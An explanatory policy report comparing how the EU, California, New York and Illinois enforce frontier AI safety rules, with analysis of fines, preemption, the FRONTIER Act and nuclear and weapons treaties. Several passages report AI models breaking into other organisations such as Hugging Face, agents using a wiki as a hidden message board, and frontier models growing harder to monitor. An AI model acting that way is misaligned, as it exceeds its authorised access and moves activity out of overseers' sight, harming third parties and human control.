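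The AI Office first used its powers three weeks after getting them, when it sent requests for information to AI developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the letters to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers and saw the process from their side. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week, so the date of 29 August given elsewhere cannot be right. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, wrote on the weekend of 29 August and that The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quoted.

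Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the EU sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many questions were about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after its public release.

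Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every developer because the Commission was already in close contact with some. The Commission would not name the recipients. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), citing the news agency Agence Europe, reported that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. The EU's first formal step may therefore have left out the two developers whose models had broken into other organisations that summer.

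### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Commission officials said in late July that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to Euronext. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a separate incident, in which its agents had used a wiki as a message board. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, refused to say when the report had arrived. The timing matters because the Act requires prompt reports, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

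Four days later Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the EU could recall models, according to KIberblick. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, having decided that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

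By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had asked for further details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So by 6 December it had announced no formal proceedings, breach findings or fines against OpenAI or Anthropic.

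A case over the summer's events would face two legal obstacles. The Act's coverage of models in internal testing is disputed, and OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before it had the power to fine. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a weakness in OpenAI's risk assessment had continued into August, or that OpenAI had given a misleading answer to one of the Commission's requests.

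### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan reported in July. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the AI Office (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The difference may come from the date or from who counts as staff, and it matters little when comparing the unit's size with its task.

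According to CSIS's figures for May, about 18 models were above the EU's compute threshold, which works out to two people per model. Those two would have to read the developer's risk report, follow up on incidents, check the developer's claims about compute and test results, and run an evaluation if needed. They would also need time for the next version, which might arrive within months. If a developer contested a case, some of the same people would have to explain the evidence to lawyers and eventually judges.

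This unit and a second one, which handles regulation and compliance, employ 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. Christoph cites a recommendation from the civil society group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists can advise the two units, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September.

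Having so few staff pushes the AI Office to rely on information from others. It has opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels cost little to run and could be very productive, because one engineer who hands over a falsified test log may save the Office months of work. But the Office still needs people who can tell a serious tip from a mistaken one.

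### The attorneys general

In the United States, the three state laws leave penalties to the state attorneys general.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties |
| Who can be penalised | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
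| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules | Attorney general |

None of the three laws lets the state order a model off the market, and SB 53 doesn't create a specialist regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general both have many other duties. New York's new office could build expertise that California lacks, if it gets enough staff.

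The best-known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

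The complaint is a good test of SB 53. It concerned a developer's departure from its own plan, the one thing the law clearly makes enforceable, and outsiders spotted the possible breach by reading published documents. But whether there was a breach depends on ambiguous wording that OpenAI wrote. If a developer can settle such an ambiguity by explaining afterwards what it meant, the state will rarely prove a violation.

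No lawsuit or fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December. The attorney general's action against xAI over sexualised images suggests that the office is generally willing to act against AI companies, though that case was easier to bring because there were identifiable victims and older laws applied.

### What a fine costs a developer with $40 billion in revenue

For a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. A $1 million fine would be 0.0025% of yearly revenue, or about 13 minutes' worth.

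A company deciding whether to break a rule also has to consider how likely a fine is. Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of learning of a breach, a 50% chance of then being able to prove it, and a 40% chance of then choosing to impose a fine. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of a fine, so the expected cost is 10% of the fine.

| Chance of a fine | Expected cost of a $1.2 billion fine | Expected cost of a $1 million fine |
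|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.2 billion | $1 million |
| 50% | $600 million | $500,000 |
| 10% | $120 million | $100,000 |
| 1% | $12 million | $10,000 |

Suppose that skipping a safety test lets the company release a model a week early and earn an extra $40 million. A $1.2 billion fine outweighs that gain if the chance of paying it is above about 3.3%. A $1 million fine is too small to outweigh it, even if the company is certain to be caught. For fines to exceed the gain, California would have to establish more than 40 violations, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. One missed test could be a single violation, or one for each day or each release.

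The EU's figure is a maximum, however. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the fine would be $120 million, and the chance of paying it would have to exceed one third to deter a breach. With two enforcement staff per model, a developer might reasonably doubt that the chance is that high.

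### Recall, reputation and lawsuits

For a company of this size, the fine may be the smallest part of the cost. If it earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, that would be about $22 million a day. If the Commission took its main models off the market and that revenue stopped, the loss would pass the maximum fine after 55 days. The company would also lose any customers who permanently switched to a competitor. The US export controls on Anthropic in June showed developers that this kind of loss is possible.

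Damage to a company's reputation can cost it as much as a fine. If a scandal drove away customers who accounted for 1% of a company's $40 billion annual revenue, it would lose $400 million a year, 400 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A hospital or bank choosing a supplier would give more weight to a public body's finding than to a campaign group's accusation. Even a $1 million fine could therefore hurt sales, because it would come with an official account of what the company had done.

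Developers can also face private lawsuits. If a model disabled a hospital network, the victims could sue its developer for far more than any state penalty, and they could use the developer's published framework as evidence of what it had promised to do. Bot Mutiny's tracker of incidents involving OpenAI's agents already lists a lawsuit.

All three of these deterrents depend on somebody discovering the breach. Reputation and liability work best after visible harm. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, customers have no scandal to react to and nobody has an injury to sue over. Fines and recalls are supposed to deal with dangerous shortcuts that have not yet hurt anyone, which are the hardest to detect. A state that wanted more deterrence would therefore gain little by doubling its $1 million fine unless it also became more likely to find breaches. It would probably do better to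 require audits, as Illinois will.

### The regimes compared

| | EU | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach that can be defined | Clear for refused or false information; vague for inadequate safeguards | Clear if the developer's plan is specific | As in California |
| Detection | Strong powers to test models; otherwise depends on what developers report | Published documents, whistleblowers and narrow incident reports | The same in outline; Illinois adds audits from 2028, New York has no whistleblower protection of its own |
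| Staff | 36 in the main unit, more in 2027 | No specialist regulator | New York has a new office |
| Penalty | Heavy, and includes recall | Very light for a large company | Very light in New York |
| Will | Requests and warnings, no formal case yet | No public case | Not yet tested |

California's main weakness is the penalty, followed closely by detection. The EU has the penalty and the legal means of detection, but it is unclear whether it has the staff and the will to enforce its rules. There is some evidence of will from its enforcement of other laws. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU had fined large technology companies billions of euros in a single week of July, so it is willing to penalise powerful American firms under those laws.

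### Weak enforcement or a normal start?

Critics can argue that the Commission has been slow and cautious. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The Commission warned in September that it could recall models, but it has announced no evaluation under its new powers. It did not send formal questions until October, about incidents it had known of since July, and almost five months after the break-in it was still reading OpenAI's answers. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the Commission to follow its questions with every step available, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines.

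The European Commission's stated approach gives them some reason to worry. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials call technical "compliance dialogues" with developers their "first tool of choice" and keep formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. These dialogues are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer changed its safeguards because of one or only replied politely.

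Defenders can reply that regulators normally ask questions before they punish anyone. The law requires the Commission to set out its findings and hear the company, and a fine based on press reports would probably not survive in court. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, whose duties began to apply to large online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening the case.

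On that timetable, the AI Office is not late. If it opens proceedings in December or January, it will have taken four or five months, about as long as the Commission took with X. The lack of a fine after four months is therefore poor evidence that the Office is weak. Better evidence is that it took two months to ask formal questions about known break-ins, although it was receiving information informally during that time and had a very small team.

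Two years may be tolerable for a case about how a social network labels accounts, but a frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time. A fine in 2028 would punish it for safeguards on a model it had long since withdrawn. To act faster, the Commission would have to use its other powers, above all evaluations, binding commitments and interim measures.

California has had enforcement powers for longer than the EU but has produced fewer public results. Its attorney general can sue without first completing a long procedure like the EU's. Investigations in California are also confidential, though, so one could be under way.

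## Why most countries have no stricter safety duty

By early December 2026 no national legislature appears to have required frontier developers to keep a model's risk below a level set by government, and regulators can't enforce a limit that the law doesn't contain. South Korea came closest, with a duty to reduce risk that sets no level. Some of the reasons legislatures have not gone further are political and would apply to almost any costly rule for a powerful industry. Others are arguments that a stricter duty would not work, which can be right even when the people making them have money at stake.

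### The veto of SB 1047

California nearly adopted such a duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required safety evaluations and a "kill switch" to shut a model down completely, and let the attorney general sue for damages, according to Just Security. Auditors and suppliers of computing power would have had duties under the bill as well, according to CSIS.

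OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold, so the threshold was probably not the decisive objection. SB 53 left out the ban on release, the kill switch and the lawsuits for damages. CSIS sees the same pattern elsewhere, with the strictest state bills failing and those closest to what companies already did becoming law.

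### The federal effort to displace state laws

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The Trump administration then tried to do without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps:

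- In December 2025 an executive order created a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

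None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order cannot repeal one, so SB 53 stayed in force.

Lawsuits can help weaken a law even without a court victory. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it before any court had ruled. EPIC says the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. The Colorado law dealt mainly with uses such as hiring and lending, so this is only indirect evidence of what would happen to a frontier safety law.

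### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, would replace much of the state law with federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Who is in the tier | Main duties added |
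|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Let a federally licensed verifier assess its safety measures continuously |

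The verifier would judge whether a developer's measures reach "acceptable levels", which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is close to a public safety standard. But the summary describes a duty to hire the verifier and open the company's records, not a duty to pass its assessment.

Birch, the hypothetical developer whose safeguards stop only 40% of dangerous requests, could therefore fail the assessment and keep selling its model, unless the federal minimum requirements prohibited this. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A final order would expire after 90 days unless there was a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. This would be the only way federal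 officials could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so it would be harder for them to repeat the export controls that Anthropic faced in June.

In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Rep. Obernolte's office says a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A state might argue that it could still ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, because such a ban does not obviously fall under any of the three subjects.

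In November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective, for example when a state law has a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

### Congress before and after the midterms

House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican Ted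 Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said their talks on a safety bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The opposition crosses party lines. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state rules on model development for three years. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes Democrats as divided between compromise and much broader regulation.

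Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. More than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the candidates for Senate leader asking for a "day-one plan" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wants outside evaluation and clear rules for AI companies, and would consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable.

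Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in a full Senate and two-thirds of the House. Any bill still pending in January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. The election makes a federal frontier law more likely, but one that Trump would sign would probably look more like the FRONTIER Act than SB 1047.

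### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported more than $24 million across all its interests. Federal disclosure reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but rarely its position, so they cannot show how much was spent opposing a safety duty.

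Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

Money on this scale gives legislators a reason to be careful, but the industry is not united. CSIS notes that OpenAI called for licensing of frontier models in 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed mandatory federal testing in June 2026. A company that sincerely wants a federal law can still lobby for a weak one that overrides state laws.

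### Britain waits for an international agreement

Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won, but its government had not passed a bill by December 2026, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

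Britain has some reason to seek international agreement before passing its own law. Most frontier developers are abroad, and a British law different from other countries' laws might lead them to delay launching their models in Britain. But Britain could do both. The EU passed its Act without waiting for a treaty, and G20 principles would not bind companies anyway. If Britain already had a law in force, it could also show the text to other governments.

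### Whether anyone knows what a safe model is

Governor Hochul objected that New York's first RAISE bill was not specific enough, and Khan doubts that agreed methods exist for measuring loss of control. Both concerns are reasonable. A legislature that required models to refuse 99% of dangerous requests would be guessing, and developers might train their models to pass that test without making them safer.

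However, governments can standardise a test before they know exactly what is safe. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) gives the example of American banks, which designed their own tests of whether they could survive a recession until the 2008 crisis. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve now writes the scenarios, while banks may use their own models to estimate losses. An AI regulator could similarly define levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires, and let developers choose how to meet them.

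The comparison is limited because the Federal Reserve can draw on records of past recessions, and there are none of AI catastrophes. Ayobami also concedes that regulators would still rely considerably on the labs' expertise. The lack of a proven standard is therefore a good argument against writing fixed numbers into a statute, but a weaker one against letting a regulator set provisional requirements and revise them.

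### Whether rules would protect the largest companies

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would harm small companies, universities and open-source developers. Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. A compliance cost of $20 million would be 0.2% of a $10 billion development budget but 20% of a $100 million one.

Legislators can mostly solve this with thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that has spent $100 million would need neither a framework nor an audit. The problem is harder for companies of any size that publish their models' weights, because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. For that reason, critics quoted by Just Security thought SB 1047's kill switch requirement would discourage open-source development. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. A strict limit on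 risk might still prevent companies from publishing the weights of some models, and whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous those models are.

### Whether a country that acts alone falls behind China

According to CSIS, the Trump administration has made winning the AI race, particularly against China, central to its policy. Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper also wants to race China, but would regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026).

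How much a safety duty would reduce America's lead over China depends on its design. If every model needs a 30-day test, each release comes 30 days later, but the delays do not add up as long as the developer can train its next model during the test. A six-month lead would shrink to five months and stay there. A rule that stopped a developer until it could prove its model safe might eliminate the lead. Some duties could even help preserve it, since a requirement to protect model weights makes them harder for Chinese companies to steal. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against an open-ended halt but a fairly weak one against testing and security rules.

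### Whether the rules would soon be out of date

Newsom also wrote in the veto message that AI rules need to keep pace with the technology. The usual way to do this is to let a regulator update the details. The FRONTIER Act does this only partly. According to its summary, the responsible official can raise the compute threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today would take only 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, and the law would not cover the new model. Ayobami suggests letting regulators examine models between 10^24 and 10^26 case by case. Companies would have less certainty, but the law would not depend on a single threshold staying right.

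### What general law already demands

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that courts and existing regulators can deal with most harms from AI. General law applies to frontier developers, and in some ways it is stricter than SB 53 because it does not let a company write its own standard.

Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. Some American courts compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose better isolation for a hacking test costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million break-in from 2% to 1%. The isolation would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so leaving it out looks negligent. In the Hugging Face case, a claimant could point out that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May, weeks before the break-in. But many states do not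 allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating a hack may count as one.

Under product liability law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, though for design defects many American courts ask whether a safer design was available. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy, and the parties later settled. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and lets courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

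Consumer protection law lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have would be an obvious target. However, the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, and it has little basis for a deception case against a developer that makes few promises about safety.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without permission. A person who did what OpenAI's models did could face prosecution. But a model is not a legal person, so prosecutors would probably have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the access. The company says its models were supposed to stay offline.

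The lawsuit over OpenAI's agents had apparently produced no public judgment on liability by early December.

### Where general law falls short

These laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity, but the person asking needs evidence of the danger, and the company usually holds that evidence.

Causation is also hard to prove. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure without a model and 30% could with its help. Of every 30 who succeed with the model, about 20 would have failed without it, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one case is about 67%. Civil courts normally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so the victim could win. If 20% could have succeeded without the model, the chance drops to 33%. Victims might then lose every case, even though a third of the attacks would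 have failed without the model.

The damage could also exceed everything the company owns. If a developer could pay at most $50 billion and its model had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill would be only $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company more than it could expect to save.

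Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed fixing this within liability law by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes, and by requiring developers to carry insurance. These measures would improve developers' incentives, but punitive damages would still require a smaller case to reach court first, and insurers would have to price a risk that nobody can measure well. Existing law deals reasonably well with limited harms to identifiable victims, but poorly with a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible.

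### The case for a public standard

The best reason for a stricter duty is that a developer stands to lose less than everyone else if its model causes harm. Competition makes this problem worse. Ayobami cites a 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without similar ones. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. A standard that binds both companies would remove that reason to weaken safeguards.

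A public standard would also hold similar models to the same requirements, as Ayobami points out. It would help courts too, since in many American states breaking a safety law is either evidence of negligence or enough to prove it.

Just Security proposes that governments license the largest training runs and that a regulator have the power to pause releases. To avoid interfering with research, the regulator could use this power only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available. This limit is a serious flaw, because the power would not have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A standard meant to prevent loss of control would also have to cover testing and internal use.

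A regulator could also set the wrong standard, and then every developer would make the same mistake. Companies might stop looking for dangers that the official test leaves out. These risks are a good reason to keep a general duty of care alongside any fixed test.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts. Better evidence could show how well safety tests predict real behaviour, how long a review delays a release, how far China is behind, and whether the threat of lawsuits changes what developers do. Someone who opposes a strict duty because current tests are unreliable ought to reconsider if the tests improve.

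Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone accepts that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would seem to pass the FRONTIER Act's test that benefits outweigh risk. Some people would release it, but others would object that customers and shareholders get most of the benefits while strangers who never agreed to the risk could die. They would want a fixed limit on the risk, however profitable the model is.

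When the 1% figure is a guess, people also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, as they do over a treaty. Legislators have to decide whether they would rather risk blocking a safe model or allowing the release of a dangerous one.

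## Comparison with treaties on earlier technologies

Advocates of a treaty on frontier AI often cite a technology that is already under international rules. Yoshua Bengio thinks agreement on AI is now in every country's rational interest, mirroring "exactly what has happened with the management of nuclear risks". If so, rivals can agree without trusting each other. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to Just Security. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, cited the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as bodies that set common technical standards, Garekar reported. UN Today instead cited early aviation, where countries built up rules piece by piece.

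Telecommunications is the weakest precedent for AI safety rules. Countries have followed shared telegraph, telephone and radio standards since 1865 because a message can't cross a border unless the equipment on both sides is compatible. A country that ignores these standards cuts itself off, but an AI model that fails a safety standard still works and may reach the market sooner, so an AI body could not rely on the same incentive.

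### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Less than a year after dropping two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, the United States proposed handing the technology to an international body. American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, designed an Atomic Development Authority that would have a worldwide monopoly over most of the dangerous work. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the design relied less on inspections than on having the authority's own scientists run the facilities. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the advisers thought an authority that only policed other people's work would know too little to recognise new threats.

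Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its own stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, banning the weapons first and introducing controls afterwards. Neither government would make the first concession. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

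Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. American officials never considered concessions on the overall plan.

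The closest AI equivalent is the proposal to reserve the largest training runs for a joint international laboratory. It would face the same difficulty if the country behind in AI expected to catch up.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The IAEA, which started work in 1957, had the smaller job of promoting civilian nuclear energy and checking that countries did not divert material to weapons. Governments approved its statute in October 1956 and it took effect the following July, so ratification explains little of the delay that Just Security attributes to a "decade-long ratification arc." Most of the decade passed before governments were ready to agree on a statute.

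The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, 25 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Its text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides countries into two groups. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

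Each country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors compare the country's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as about enough for a bomb, so inspectors know roughly how much they are looking for.

Iraq showed the weakness of relying on inspections of declared sites. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but it was secretly trying to enrich uranium at others. The IAEA learned how far the work had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments agreed on a stronger form of inspection in 1997, though countries can choose whether to accept it.

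The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because both wanted to stop other countries, including West Germany, from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty did not limit their own arsenals, and the two countries did not agree on any limits until 1972. Bengio is therefore right that rivals can find a shared interest in managing a dangerous technology, but the interest they shared in 1968 was in restricting other countries.

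An AI treaty on the same pattern would let the United States and China keep their frontier models while stopping other countries from building them. The two governments might find that much easier than limiting themselves. Such a treaty would also exempt the leading developers from international inspection and confirm what many other countries already suspect about AI treaties.

### Biological and chemical weapons

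Governments tried to restrict poison weapons long before they could manufacture them on a large scale. The National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Genesis and Historical Development* traces the first international agreement to 1675, and a declaration of 1899 banned shells designed to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915 anyway. A protocol banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war took effect in 1928, but countries could still make and store them.

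The Biological Weapons Convention, which also bans possession, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Agreement was fairly easy because the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and the convention had no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can only complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

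The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and kept a large secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its plants in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* estimated that the number of countries that had biological weapons or were actively seeking them had risen from five to about a dozen since the convention took effect.

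The chemical weapons treaty took much longer to negotiate, but it has inspectors. Negotiators worked for some twenty years after 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Walker (2022), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, partly credits the end of the Cold War for the agreement. Nonproliferation eLearning adds that a 1984 US draft treaty and the use of gas in the Iran–Iraq War had sped up the talks. Agreement was also easier because gas is of limited use against soldiers in protective suits, so the major powers were giving up little.

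Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare facilities that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors visit to confirm the declarations. *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, by the OPCW, which runs the inspections, explains that any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and that the other member may not refuse. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons against its own people, and Walker describes Russia's attempts to kill opponents with nerve agents.

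The same methods would work less well for biology. Tucker points out that a military needs tons of a chemical weapon but only a small amount of a biological one. Vaccine plants use equipment similar to that used for making biological weapons and can flush away the evidence within hours, so a judgement about cheating may depend on what the owners intended. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol after finding 37 serious problems with it. American officials thought it would expose trade secrets and biodefence work without catching determined cheats.

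The Obama administration also declined to support the protocol. Klotz (2019) objects that the protocol's main purpose was transparency rather than verification. This distinction matters for AI because access to a developer's logs could make cheating riskier even if inspectors could never prove that a country had no secret project.

Frontier AI is like chemistry during training, which needs a conspicuous industrial site. Once trained, a model is more like biology, because it is easy to hide and has both peaceful and hostile uses.

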